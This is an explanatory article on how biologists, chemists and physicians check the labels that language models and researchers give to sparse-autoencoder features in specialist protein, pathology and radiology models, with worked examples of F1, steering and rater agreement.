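# How biologists, chemists and physicians check what the features inside specialist AI models mean

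## How features get their labels and what a domain expert can check

A specialist model is an AI model trained mainly on data from one scientific or medical field, such as protein sequences, genomes, the gene activity of single cells, tissue slides or chest X-rays. Its builders choose the training data and the objective, but they don't write the rules that turn an input into an output. The model learns those rules during training and stores them in millions or billions of numbers. Interpretability researchers try to recover some of the rules by studying the model's internal activity, and they often produce a list of named features. A feature in a protein model might be named "zinc finger" (a small protein fold that holds a zinc ion and often binds DNA), and a feature in a tissue model might be named "lymphocytes" (a class of white blood cell).

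A biologist or physician who wants to learn something from a specialist model, or to look for hidden errors in it, will read the names of its features, not the numbers behind them. These names often come from a language model or from an interpretability researcher with no training in the field. To find out whether the names are accurate, a biologist, chemist or physician has to check them against evidence, which requires some idea of how a feature arises, who names it and what the name implies.

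### From internal activity to features

The models discussed here split their input into small pieces, called tokens, and pass them through a series of layers. At each layer, every token has its own list of numbers. MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that drafts the findings section of a chest X-ray report, has 32 layers in its language part and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. The number at a given position in the list usually doesn't stand for a single concept, such as pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) or a pacemaker. An explainer by Google PAIR, a research group at Google, describes how one position can respond to many different concepts, perhaps because models need to represent more concepts than they have positions. Researchers call such a position polysemantic, and one that stands for a single concept monosemantic.

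A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small second network that tries to undo the mixing. It has an encoder and a decoder:

$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

Here $x$ is the model's list of numbers for one token, and $f$ is a much longer list with one entry per feature. The encoder multiplies $x$ by a table of learned weights, adds an offset, and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets most entries to zero. The nonzero entries are the active features, and the size of each is its activation strength. Each feature has a fixed direction in the model's internal space, stored as one column of $W_{dec}$. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's activation strength and adds the results to get $\hat{x}$, the rebuilt version of $x$. Training adjusts the weights to bring $\hat{x}$ as close as possible to $x$.

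The SAE has four times as many entries as the original, so it could copy $x$ trivially if all of them were free to be active. The sparsity constraint allows only a few to be active at once, which forces the SAE to find directions that recur across many inputs. In the simplest version, $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the training objective penalises activity. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, put the usual share of active features below 1%. Nothing in the objective rewards features that a person could name, so a separate procedure has to test whether the recurring directions match human concepts.

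The MAIRA-2 study is a good example because its team published labels and scores for nearly every feature. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) ran 158,555 chest X-ray studies through the model and collected 34.7 million lists of 4,096 numbers from a middle layer, one list per token. They kept only the last of each image's 1,369 tokens. Their SAE expanded each list to 16,384 features. Its function $\sigma$ keeps only the strongest activations in each batch, so an average of 256 features (about 1.6%) are active per token. The SAE also used a "Matryoshka" design, in which nested groups of features must each rebuild the input on their own. This is meant to stop one concept from splitting across several features. The team later found that it had accidentally reversed the group sizes, which seems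 to have made the features slightly less interpretable.

### How a language model writes a label and grades it

Nobody can read through 16,384 features by hand, so Bouzid and colleagues adapted a method from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024).

1. From a random sample of 500,000 token positions, the team drew 50 examples per feature. Half came from positions where the feature was silent and half from the top tenth of its activation strengths.
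2. OpenAI's GPT-4o received the text of each example up to the token in question, the next 100 characters, and the activation strength on a scale from 0 to 9. Its task was to write the shortest explanation that fits the pattern. That explanation is the label.
3. In a fresh set of calls, GPT-4o received the label together with new examples, one at a time, and had to predict whether the feature was active. There were 200 per feature, half active and half silent where the data allowed, from patients who had not supplied the labelling examples.
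4. The team compared the predictions with the actual activity. The result is the detection score.

Earlier work had cast doubt on how reliably models of the GPT-4 family understand chest X-rays, so GPT-4o labelled MAIRA-2's features without seeing the images. The labelling prompt contained a placeholder word in place of each image. Microsoft Research's *Model Card for MAIRA-2-SAE*, which accompanies the published features, calls the labels "necessarily limited" for this reason.

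The team expressed the detection score as F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of "active" predictions that are right. Recall is the share of truly active examples that the predictions catch. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose 100 of 200 examples are active, and GPT-4o predicts activity for 120, of which 90 are correct. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.90, and F1 is about 0.82. Tossing a coin for each example gives an F1 of about 0.5, which Bouzid and colleagues take as the chance level.

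Of the 16,384 features, 288 (1.8%) scored above 0.75 and 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5. The high scorers included features with labels about surgical clips, a twisted or calcified aorta, the placement or removal of chest tubes, and the use of the word "however". The low scorers tended to have generic labels. Seventeen features shared the label "Comparative analysis of current and prior imaging findings", with a score of 0.50. A feature active on 99.3% of positions scored 0.40.

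Mid-range F1 scores are weaker evidence than a chance level of 0.5 suggests. If GPT-4o answers "active" every time on a balanced set, precision is 0.5, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.67. A label vague enough to fit any radiology report could therefore score 0.67 without identifying anything specific. The study offers some evidence that this happens, because recall was consistently higher than precision, which the team reads as a sign of non-specific labels.

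A label can score highly and still be wrong. Two features on the paper's list of the best-scoring ones, at 0.91 and 0.88, have labels about image tags in double square brackets. The labelling prompt used those brackets to mark the token in question, and MAIRA-2 never received them. The features probably respond to the position of the image, and GPT-4o described the marker instead. If the same marker appeared during grading, it would have predicted activity very well, and the mistaken labels would have scored highly as a result.

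The score is also limited in what it covers. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from a feature's strongest examples describe those examples well but fail on weaker ones. Bouzid and colleagues took their grading examples from the top fifth of activation strengths, so their scores hardly test the labels on weak activations. When Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well 81 labels fitted about 700 text passages, the rank correlation between the ratings and the detection scores was 0.59. A correlation of this size makes the scores useful for sorting thousands of features, but it is rather weak grounds for trusting the label of any single feature.

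The paper and its five appendices describe no review of the labels by radiologists. GPT-4o wrote and graded the labels, and the team produced the worked examples in GPT-4o's instructions together with another language model, Anthropic's Claude. Nobody knows how many of the 288 best labels a radiologist would accept, or how many of the 7,500 worst features follow a pattern that is plain on the X-ray but absent from the text. When the team added the findings section of the report as a substitute for the image, the number of interpretable features did not rise. This is slight evidence against the idea that the missing images are the problem, though much of the labelling text already contained parts of that section. Two features also share the label "Elevation of the hemidiaphragm" (one half of the diaphragm sits too high), and a radiologist looking at the images might find that the features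 are the same, or that one of them is associated with a particular cause.

*MedSAE* (2025) applied the approach used on MAIRA-2 to another chest X-ray model and had MedGemma, Google's medical vision-language model, name the features from images. Its conclusion states that validation by medical experts "remains necessary". In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) used MedGemma to describe features of CT and MRI models and, in separate calls, to pick the right description out of five. MedGemma ranked the right description first for 83 of 100 features in one model and 70 of 100 in the other, where guessing would give 20. They also call expert evaluation "a key next step". Bouzid and colleagues call automatic labelling in specialised domains "quite difficult" in their conference poster.

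### What happened when the team turned features up

A label can also fit a feature's examples but be wrong about what the model does with the feature. Bouzid and colleagues tested this by steering. They multiplied a feature's decoder direction by 10 and added it to MAIRA-2's internal state at every token while the model wrote its report. If the label is right about what the feature does, only the report's content on that subject should change. GPT-4o compared the steered and unsteered reports and scored the changes on and off the subject. The team tested 67 features across 7,906 studies, having searched for features likely to work.

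The results were mostly poor. In about 35% of cases nothing observable changed. Changes confined to the label's subject were rare, occurring in at most 11.3% of reports for any one feature. For the pleural effusion feature, 27.4% of reports changed both on and off the subject. Several features with high detection scores changed unrelated content in more than half of the reports but changed the labelled subject in almost none. One of these, labelled "Mention of scoliosis in radiological comparisons" (scoliosis is a sideways curve of the spine), had a detection score of 0.90. In the paper's example, turning it up produced mentions of calcified lymph nodes, known sarcoidosis and wires from chest surgery, but no mention of scoliosis.

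A physician needs to review even the successful cases. The feature with the 11.3% figure represents clear lungs. In one report, the unsteered model had described a new opacity that raised concern about pneumonia. Steering replaced this with a statement that the lungs are clear, and GPT-4o gave full marks because the change exactly matched the feature's subject. That is good evidence about the feature, but the steered report no longer mentions the opacity.

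It is hard to tell whether the failures mean the labels are wrong. The SAE may instead have failed to separate the concepts, the same push at every token may be too crude, or GPT-4o may have misjudged the change. Some changes outside a label's subject follow real clinical patterns, as when adding fluid around the lung also adds partial lung collapse. A report that already describes fluid on both sides can change only a little when the feature is pushed.

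In *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) chose which features to steer without labelling them. They switched off candidate features one at a time in chest X-ray models and used an automatic metric to count the errors in the resulting reports. They then suppressed the features that seemed to cause errors and amplified those that seemed to prevent them. A composite quality score rose by 5.4% in RadVLM and by 7.2% and 17.0% in two other models. RadVLM's steered reports missed 654 fewer findings across the test set but contained 1,112 more false ones. Radiologists would have to judge whether that is a good trade, and the study used only automatic metrics. It does show that one can measure a feature's effect on a model without naming the feature.

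### Three claims inside a label

Anyone who labels a feature claims that the examples activating it share a property, that the label describes that property, and that the model uses it. Any one of these three claims can be false while the other two are true.

Researchers can test whether a feature's examples have anything in common without giving the feature a label. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, showed a reader five short texts, four of which activated a feature, and asked which was the odd one out. Human accuracy averaged 65% over 56 features of a small language model, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven. The readers were the authors themselves, which is acceptable for ordinary text because most people can see what ordinary sentences have in common. For a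 specialist model, even this test needs a domain expert, because five stretches of amino acids look equally meaningless to a layperson even when a structural biologist would spot the same binding site in four of them.

Domain experts are best placed to judge whether a feature's label fits. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples from language models of plausible labels that were wrong. An existing label described one feature as responding to web development instructions, but texts written to fit that label did not activate it at all. The feature responds to material on the programming language Dart. Another feature was labeled "third-person singular verbs" but responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. Any attentive reader could catch these errors, but catching similar ones in biology takes training. For example, a label might name a protein family when the feature responds to one loop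 of the fold, or "inflammation" when it responds to a single cell type.

A feature can get a low detection score because its examples share nothing or because its label misses what they share. Kim and colleagues built a tool to distinguish these cases and had three people use it on 16,384 features of Gemma-2-9b, a general language model from Google. The users classed 45 to 51% of the features as well explained and roughly 45% as having no coherent pattern. Only the small remainder had a pattern that the labels missed. These totals are rough, because each user judged only about a hundred features by hand and a classifier, which was not very accurate, sorted the rest. A more useful result is that a rule based on automatic scores alone placed 58% of the patternless features among the well-explained ones. The three users, whom the paper calls "domain experts", are experts in interpretability.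 They could judge features of everyday text, but the study does not show what a biologist would see. Nobody has sorted MAIRA-2's 7,500 low-scoring features in this way.

Even a good domain expert cannot tell by looking at examples whether the model uses the concept in a feature's label. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the case of an SAE trained on data in which profession and gender are correlated. Examples that fit "nurse" will also fit "woman", and an intervention based on either label may fail on data where the two are not correlated. Medical data contain many such correlations. For example, patients with collapsed lungs often have chest tubes, so on most X-rays from a hospital ward, an expert would accept either "collapsed lung" or "chest tube" as a feature's label.

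A good automatic score also does not show that a feature reflects something the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the learned weights of language models with random numbers, trained SAEs on the result, and ran the usual labelling. In many settings the labels scored about as well as those from the trained models. A random network can still preserve the structure of its input, so a feature can fire reliably on one particular word. MAIRA-2's "however" feature might be of this kind, and Bouzid and colleagues report no comparison with random weights. Wesp and colleagues made that comparison for medical images, measuring how consistently a feature's top images show the same organs. The random network scored between 0.04 and 0.20, the general-purpose vision model DINOv3 between 0.36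 and 0.71, and BiomedParse, which was built for biomedical images, between 0.04 and 0.39, overlapping with the random network.

To show that a model uses a feature, researchers have to change the model or its inputs, for example by ablation, which means switching the feature off. The results may not agree with the evidence from the examples that activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes a model write words to do with reputation, although no simple description fits the texts that activate it. A domain expert can help with these tests by proposing a rival explanation, such as that the feature responds to the tube and not the lung, and by judging whether the altered output is medically right. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a critique of feature-based interpretability, repeats the advice to treat automatic labels only as hypotheses about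 what a feature stands for. If an expert inspects the examples, a label can become well supported as a description of them, but not yet as a claim about the model's reasoning.

### Outcomes of a review, and agreement between reviewers

A domain expert's review of a feature can end in four ways. The label is *confirmed* if the expert accepts it as it is. It is *corrected* if the expert makes it more exact, as in the change from "web development" to "Dart". It is *overturned* if the expert rejects it, as a grammarian would reject "third-person singular verbs" for a feature that responds to one word in film titles. The line between correcting a label and overturning it is partly subjective. The feature stays *unnamed* if the expert can't label it, either because the examples have nothing in common or because the expert sees a resemblance for which the field has no term. Readers can't tell which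 reason applies if a study reports only a count of unnamed features. None of the four outcomes establishes that the model uses the concept.

Since these are judgements, it matters whether a second expert would make the same ones, above all in blinded studies such as Histoscope, where experts' ratings are the main evidence. The obvious measure is the percentage of items on which two raters agree, but that figure flatters them when one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

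$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In a hypothetical example, two pathologists sort features into monosemantic and polysemantic, agree on 80% of them, and each call 82% monosemantic. If they had answered at random at those rates, both would have said "monosemantic" for 0.82 × 0.82 = 67% of the features and "polysemantic" for 0.18 × 0.18 = 3%. Chance agreement is therefore about 0.70, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or about 0.32 with unrounded inputs. A kappa of 0.32 is usually considered only fair, even though the pathologists agreed on 80% of the features.

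If each pathologist had called half of the features monosemantic, chance agreement would have been 0.50, and the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60. A low kappa may therefore mean that nearly all the features looked alike to the raters, which left few cases for testing their agreement, rather than that the raters were careless. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the three interpretability researchers reached kappas between 0.48 and 0.66 on the features that more than one of them had judged by hand. They differed mainly in how strictly they judged whether a feature was well explained.

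## Labels checked against databases and reference lists written by experts

Asking biologists to check thousands of features is slow, so many teams studying protein models compare the features with notes that biologists have already written. Curators of protein databases record where a protein binds a metal, which parts of it fold into a known shape and which family it belongs to. If a feature is active on the stretches that curators have marked as zinc fingers and almost nowhere else, "zinc finger" is a reasonable label. The standard here comes from curators who have never seen the feature, whereas for MAIRA-2 it came from the language model that wrote the labels.

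### How InterPLM matches features to Swiss-Prot

*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) applied this idea to ESM-2, a model that learns by predicting hidden amino acids in protein sequences. Simon and Zou used its smallest version, which has six layers and 320 numbers per amino acid, and trained an SAE with 10,240 features for each layer. They sampled 50,000 proteins from Swiss-Prot, the part of the UniProt protein database that curators review by hand, and used its annotations to mark which of 433 concepts applied to each amino acid. The concepts included binding sites, zinc fingers and disulfide bonds (links between two sulfur-containing amino acids). They then matched features to concepts in four steps.

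1. They rescaled every feature so that its strongest activation was 1.
2. They counted a feature as "on" at an amino acid if its activation passed a threshold, and tried five thresholds from 0 to 0.8.
3. On half of the proteins, they calculated F1 for every pair of feature and concept and kept the best threshold for each pair.
4. They recalculated F1 on the other half. A pair counted as a match if F1 was above 0.5 on both halves.

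Ordinary F1 doesn't suit proteins very well, because curators often annotate a whole domain (a part of a protein that folds as a unit) while a feature picks out a few amino acids inside it. One feature is active on two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. It found all 45 of these domains in the test set and was never active elsewhere, so its precision was perfect. But the domains are hundreds of amino acids long, so its recall was 0.011 and its F1 would have been about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted precision by amino acid and recall by domain:

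$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct "on" amino acids}}{\text{all "on" amino acids}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{domains with at least one correct "on" amino acid}}{\text{all domains}}$$

With this change, recall and F1 for the tyrosine recombinase feature both rise to 1.0. The change is sensible because the feature identifies the domain every time, but it also makes the test lenient about what the label means. The feature responds to two positions, and "tyrosine recombinase domain" gets a perfect score as its label. A biologist would still want to know what those two amino acids do.

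In the best layer, Simon and Zou counted 2,548 features that matched a concept, compared with at most 46 of the model's original 320 positions. The features covered up to 143 concepts, while the original positions covered 15. The count of 2,548 may be slightly too high. It is 25% of the 10,240 features, but they also report that fewer than 20% of features have a Swiss-Prot label. The methods section describes a count of feature-concept pairs, so a feature that matches two concepts may be counted twice. On either figure, at least three quarters of the features have no label from the database.

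As a control, Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's weights, trained new SAEs on the shuffled model and repeated the matching against Swiss-Prot. The shuffled model produced hundreds of features that respond to a single type of amino acid, but none for biological concepts. Heap and colleagues had found that automatic labelling scores often fail to distinguish trained language models from random ones. Matching against Swiss-Prot does distinguish them if concepts as simple as "this amino acid is glycine" are excluded.

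A feature can score well above the cutoff and still get the wrong label. Three neighbouring features matched the barrel-shaped part of TonB-dependent receptors, proteins in the outer membrane of bacteria, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Simon and Zou looked at the structures of the proteins that activate each feature and found that only the first feature is specific to these receptors. The other two respond to barrels of this kind in general, so someone who knew protein structure had to correct the database's label for them.

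A match between a feature and a database label also doesn't show whether the model uses the feature. Simon and Zou tested this for one simple pattern, the glycine that recurs at every third position in collagen. When they increased the activation of three features for this pattern at a single glycine, ESM-2 gave a higher probability to glycine three positions further on. Increasing features that respond to glycine in general affected only the position where they were increased. This is good evidence that the model uses the three features, but there is no equally simple test for features that match binding sites or enzyme families.

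### Labels from Claude, and gaps in the database

Simon and Zou used a language model to describe features they could not label with Swiss-Prot. They picked 1,200 features at random and, for each one, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a table of proteins that activate the feature to different degrees, the amino acids involved, and Swiss-Prot's information about each protein. Claude wrote a description and a one-sentence summary, then used them to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the feature. The median correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.72.

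That figure is harder to interpret because Claude also had the Swiss-Prot information on the new proteins, so a description that names a protein family may succeed because the same name appears in the entry. Claude also predicted only the strongest activation in each protein, not its position, so a label could be wrong about which part of the protein the feature responds to and still score well. Simon and Zou point out that the accuracy of Claude's descriptions was almost unrelated to how well a feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept (a correlation of 0.11), and take this as a sign that the method also works for features outside the database's categories. One of their example features responds to a coil-like fold that Swiss-Prot doesn't annotate and that occurs in proteins with quite different functions. Claude described the fold, but its predictions for this feature were worse. The paper's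 results and methods sections don't mention any review of Claude's labels by biologists outside the team.

Some mismatches seemed to come from missing annotations in the database. One feature marks a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short motif found in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activate the feature had a Nudix annotation in Swiss-Prot. In the remaining protein, the sequence around the active position looked much like a Nudix box, and InterPro, another protein database, lists a Nudix motif for it. InterPro also supported a second case, a missing domain annotation in a protein-cutting enzyme. In a third case, Simon and Zou proposed new binding sites in bacterial enzymes that attach sugars, but they say these sites still need validation.

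The paper concludes that false positives "often" indicate missing annotations, but it supports this with examples and gives no rate. When a feature is active outside its annotated concept, the database may be missing an annotation, or the feature's label may be too narrow, as with the two barrel features. Measuring how common each case is would require checking all of a feature's false positives, or a random sample of them, against evidence that was not used in the labelling.

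Biologists reviewed the paper on PREreview, a public site where researchers comment on preprints. They welcomed the comparisons with shuffled weights and with the model's original positions, but asked why the Nudix protein had no annotation. Biologists usually annotate a protein by searching for similar sequences with a tool called BLAST and copying what curators wrote about them. The reviewers also asked whether TrEMBL, the automatically annotated part of UniProt, already had the label. If BLAST or TrEMBL provides the label, biologists can get it more easily without the feature. For the sugar-attaching enzymes, the reviewers asked how similar the proteins are to each other and where the textual evidence for the proposed function is. They also asked why the study covered only the smallest ESM-2.

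In a revised version of *InterPLM*, which later appeared in Nature Methods, Simon and Zou found that the 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2 captured substantially more interpretable concepts than the 8-million-parameter version. The revised abstract still presents finding missing annotations as an application and does not mention a comparison with BLAST.

### More databases, and agents that write every label

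To address the gaps in Swiss-Prot, Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025), in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, matched features against more than 20 sources. They also tested, without using annotations, whether the regions where a feature is active in different proteins have the same three-dimensional shape. If they do, the feature corresponds to something consistent, even if no curator has named it. Of 10,240 features, 615 (6%) passed this test on proteins that the team had not used before and that biologists know only from DNA in environmental samples.

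Silberg and colleagues also report at least 491 missing annotations in CATH, a database that classifies protein domains by shape. These are stronger candidates than the Nudix case because shape is a different kind of evidence from sequence similarity. They remain candidates until a curator accepts them, and the abstract doesn't mention a biologist reviewing a sample. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) explores a related method that uses the local geometry around each amino acid instead of curated labels.

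The largest set of labels comes from Biohub (2026), a nonprofit research organisation that released the protein model ESMC in May 2026. The main SAE for ESMC has 16,384 features, each with a written description. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* that a group of GPT-5 agents wrote the descriptions based on the Swiss-Prot proteins that activate each feature. On the dataset page, *ESMC SAE Features*, Biohub calls the descriptions its "best understanding" and warns that they may miss complex meanings, or features that are rarely active in Swiss-Prot. It also gives an activation threshold above which users can rely on the description. The page does not mention biologists reviewing any of the labels.

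A sample of the labels would be worth reviewing, as the first few show. According to its description, feature 7 marks one position in coiled coils, long twisted helices that repeat every seven amino acids, and should peak at every seventh position. A structural biologist could check that in minutes. Feature 9 is described as marking collagen repeats, helices that cross cell membranes, and stretches rich in proline and glycine. These may have something in common, or the feature may be polysemantic and the agents listed everything they saw. Feature 14 supposedly marks a protein's "principal functional region", often near one end. A great many proteins have such a region, but the feature is active in only about 4% of those Biohub counted (7.7 million of 208 million). Readers can't tell from the label what distinguishes those proteins from the rest.

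Other researchers already rely on the labels. Hu and colleagues used ESMC's features to sort 4,868 microbial enzymes into 161 classes by the reaction they speed up, then used the GPT-5 labels to explain the results. The feature most informative about hydrolases, enzymes that split molecules with water, has a label about the geometry of a well-known hydrolase active site. They say that matches like this give their approach "face validity". But the enzymes in their test also come from Swiss-Prot. If the agents saw that a feature's strongest examples were hydrolases, a label that fits hydrolases is not independent evidence.

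The study bears on the reviewers' question about BLAST. On 974 test enzymes, BLAST identified the right class for 80.5%, compared with 78.9% for the simplest version of the ESMC features and 85.6% for a version that added activation strengths. BLAST found no similar protein for 123 of the enzymes, and the simple features placed the right class among their top five predictions for 62% of these. Sequence search is therefore about as good as the simple features overall, and the features are most useful where it finds nothing. The predictions don't use the features' 16,384 descriptions, so these results don't test whether the descriptions are correct.

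### Reference descriptions for tumours

In pathology, the study of disease in tissue, no database marks every cell on a slide the way Swiss-Prot marks amino acids. Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) wrote their own references in *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*. Their benchmark, MorphoRecoveryBench, covers six organs with seven tasks, such as telling two types of lung cancer apart. The team collected the known visible signs of 11 tumour classes from the literature, giving priority to World Health Organization guidelines. A board-certified pathologist then removed generic or ambiguous terms and approved a one- to three-sentence description of each class.

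The method under test, SCOPE, works in the opposite direction from an SAE. It starts with 989 named concepts, which the team mined from the captions of teaching videos by pathologists, and looks for the ones that a tissue classifier relies on. A model trained on images and captions turns both the tissue and the concept names into lists of numbers in the same space. The dense way to attribute concepts is to measure how similar the image is to each name separately. The sparse way makes the concepts compete:

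$$u = \underset{x \ge 0}{\arg\min}\; \lVert Cx - z \rVert_2^2 + 2\lambda \lVert x \rVert_1$$

Here $z$ is the image's list of numbers, each column of $C$ is the direction of one concept, and $x$ holds the amount of each concept. The first term penalises poor reconstruction of the image. The second penalises the total amount of concepts, so most amounts end up at zero. SCOPE multiplies each remaining amount by the weight that the classifier gives to that concept's direction to get the concept's contribution to the decision. It averages the contributions over many slides, and GPT-5.2 writes a short description of the tumour class from these averages.

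GPT-5.2 also compared each description with the pathologist's reference. Precision is the share of the description's claims that fit the reference, and recall is the share of the reference that the description covers.

| How concepts were chosen | Average F1 over 11 classes |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.09 |
| Dense similarity, all concepts | 0.11 |
| Dense similarity, top 25 per image tile | 0.31 |
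| Sparse, per image tile | 0.47 |
| Sparse, per slide (SCOPE) | 0.50 |

The difference between dense attribution and random choice was not statistically significant, even though the classifier built on dense scores worked well. On the lung task, its AUROC (the chance that it ranks a random slide of one class above a random slide of the other) was 0.95, but its description of squamous lung cancer scored zero. A casual reader might have been satisfied with an accurate classifier and a fluent description in medical vocabulary, so a reference from outside the system was needed to expose the problem.

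A pathologist graded 47 of the descriptions by the same rules as GPT-5.2, and their F1 scores correlated at 0.87, so GPT-5.2 is a fair substitute for this pathologist on this task. The rules were generous, since they counted any well-known clinical correlate of a feature in the reference as a match. The random baseline, which shows how much this generosity raises scores, is 0.09 on average but 0.23 for basal-like breast cancer, where many common terms happen to fit.

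The pathologist's review of the errors is perhaps more useful than the scores. The most common error was naming a concept that doesn't belong in the organ. Some of these errors seem to come from the image-and-caption model, which gives almost identical numbers to "clear nucleus" and "corp rond" (an abnormal skin cell), although they look different under a microscope. The choice of this model made a large difference to the description scores. Two alternatives also supported accurate classifiers, but their descriptions scored 0.27 and 0.22.

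### Whether biology supplies a ground truth

People who favour this design argue that biologists can check a feature against decades of experiments on proteins and cells, which curators have written up without any knowledge of the model. Language lacks such a reference. For example, there is no authoritative list of sarcastic sentences to compare with a chatbot feature that seems to stand for "sarcasm". Simon and Zou compare biology to board games, where researchers can check a feature against the actual position of the pieces. They add that biological features are harder to evaluate because the work takes domain expertise.

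*AI for Biologists* (2026), a review of biological models, supports nearly the opposite view. It compares learning biology from data to deciphering an extinct language, where "no living speaker can confirm the grammar" and the only texts are laboratory measurements. On this view, a database is a partial translation. For example, *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that the Eukaryotic Linear Motif database, a standard collection of short functional patterns in proteins, held only about 350 patterns as of 2025, because finding one by experiment is slow.

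A reference that holds only what biologists already know can't label a feature for an unknown concept. The test groups that feature with those that mean nothing, even though it might reveal something new. Simon and Zou also dropped concepts that were too rare in their sample, so features for those concepts had nothing to match. *RumiFold*, a 2026 study of a language model that folds proteins, compared features with more than 9,000 Swiss-Prot concepts, about twenty times as many as *InterPLM* used. It labelled 13.7% of the features, compared with 1.1% for an untrained set of directions. Most of the labelled features detect a protein family or domain, the kinds of concept that curators have recorded most thoroughly.

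Whether a feature matches a database entry also depends partly on the size of the SAE, which researchers choose. Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview* explains that a small SAE may have one feature for all metal-binding sites, while a larger one may have separate features for zinc fingers, iron-sulfur clusters and calcium-binding loops. This matters when teams compare models by their number of matches, as *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does for versions of ESM-2.

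Lazard and colleagues found both problems in their own benchmark. The references describe in broad terms what specialists agree on, while SCOPE's descriptions tend to be specific, which can lower precision even when the extra detail is true. The references also summarise many studies, and a single hospital collection may not contain every sign they mention, which limits recall. Some of the apparent failures came from a third limit, the vocabulary, because the list of 989 concepts was incomplete. When the team added the missing concepts that the references mention, average F1 rose by 5 points, and by 22 points for one type of liver cancer.

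A reference also describes the disease, not the classifier. If a classifier relied on a staining artefact, an accurate description of what it detected would score zero, while a false description copied from a textbook would score well. Agreement with the reference alone therefore can't show that a description is true of the classifier.

A match on new proteins, with a shuffled model as the control, is good evidence that a label is at least roughly right, and no panel of biologists could produce thousands of such matches. The lack of a match is evidence of very little. In every protein study that reports the share of features with a match, most have none, and someone still has to examine those. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, a study of what makes small antibody fragments withstand heat, concludes that finding the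 meaning of features "still heavily relies on manual expert analysis". Because no reference exists for the 34 descriptions that SCOPE produced for tumour classes whose appearance is largely unknown, Lazard and colleagues suggest having experts grade the proposed signs on new patients and testing whether the grades correlate with the class.

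## Domain experts who name features as members of the research team

Some teams invite domain experts to join them and name the features. The expert usually becomes a co-author, knows where each feature comes from and how the team hopes to use it, and writes or approves its label. This arrangement suits pathology because a pathologist can often see at once what a set of tissue images has in common.

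### How two pathologists named the features of Virchow2

Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, describe one such project, PICASSO. They worked on Virchow2, a pathology model that turns a small patch of a tissue slide into a list of 1,280 numbers. They took 11,603 slides covering 32 types of cancer from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection, and cut them into about 154 million patches, each 128 micrometres wide. They trained an SAE on roughly 120 million of these. At most 30 of its 40,960 features can be active on any one patch, which is enough to recover over 80% of the variation in Virchow2's numbers. About 10,000 features are active on more than one patch in a thousand.

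Two board-certified pathologists, both co-authors, named the features. They first looked at the patches that activate a feature most strongly and described any dominant pattern in standard terms, such as "dense lymphocytes" or "glandular structures", which was enough to name some features.

For many others it wasn't. A patch usually contains several things, such as tumour cells, connective tissue and immune cells, and the strongest examples of a feature may share more than one of them. The differences that matter for a diagnosis can also be subtle. A pathologist may need to see normal nuclei to notice that others are slightly too dark, and a page of patches that all show the feature at full strength has no normal nuclei for comparison.

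The team therefore built Emb2Img, an image generator that draws a tissue patch from a list of Virchow2's numbers. To examine feature $j$, they started from the feature activations $f$ of a real patch, raised the activation of that one feature and held the others fixed:

$$\hat{x}(\alpha) = W_{dec}\,(f + \alpha\,e_j) + b_{dec}$$

Here $e_j$ is a list with a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere, and $\alpha$ is the amount added. Emb2Img generated an image from $\hat{x}(\alpha)$ for each of several increasing values of $\alpha$, and the pathologists noted what changed across the series. When the team increased a lymphocyte feature, more lymphocytes appeared from one image to the next. Other researchers had earlier used generated images in a similar way with dermatologists.

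A series like this is probably better evidence for a label than a page of examples, but it depends on a second model that learned from the same patches. If two signs nearly always occur together in those patches, Emb2Img may draw both when the feature stands for only one. The pathologists also had an idea of what they would see, because they used the series to refine labels they had already given.

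The number of features the pathologists reviewed is unclear. The methods section describes the procedure as if it applied to every feature, which would have meant inspecting thousands of image sets, but gives no number. The main text and figures name about 40 features at most. A chart of features that distinguish 14 cancer types has 15 labels, three of which appear twice: "glandular tumor", "tumor with fibrosis" and "tumor in cribriform pattern" (cribriform means sieve-like). In each case, two features that the SAE separated have the same name. The paper gives the number of lymphocyte features as ten in the results and five in the methods.

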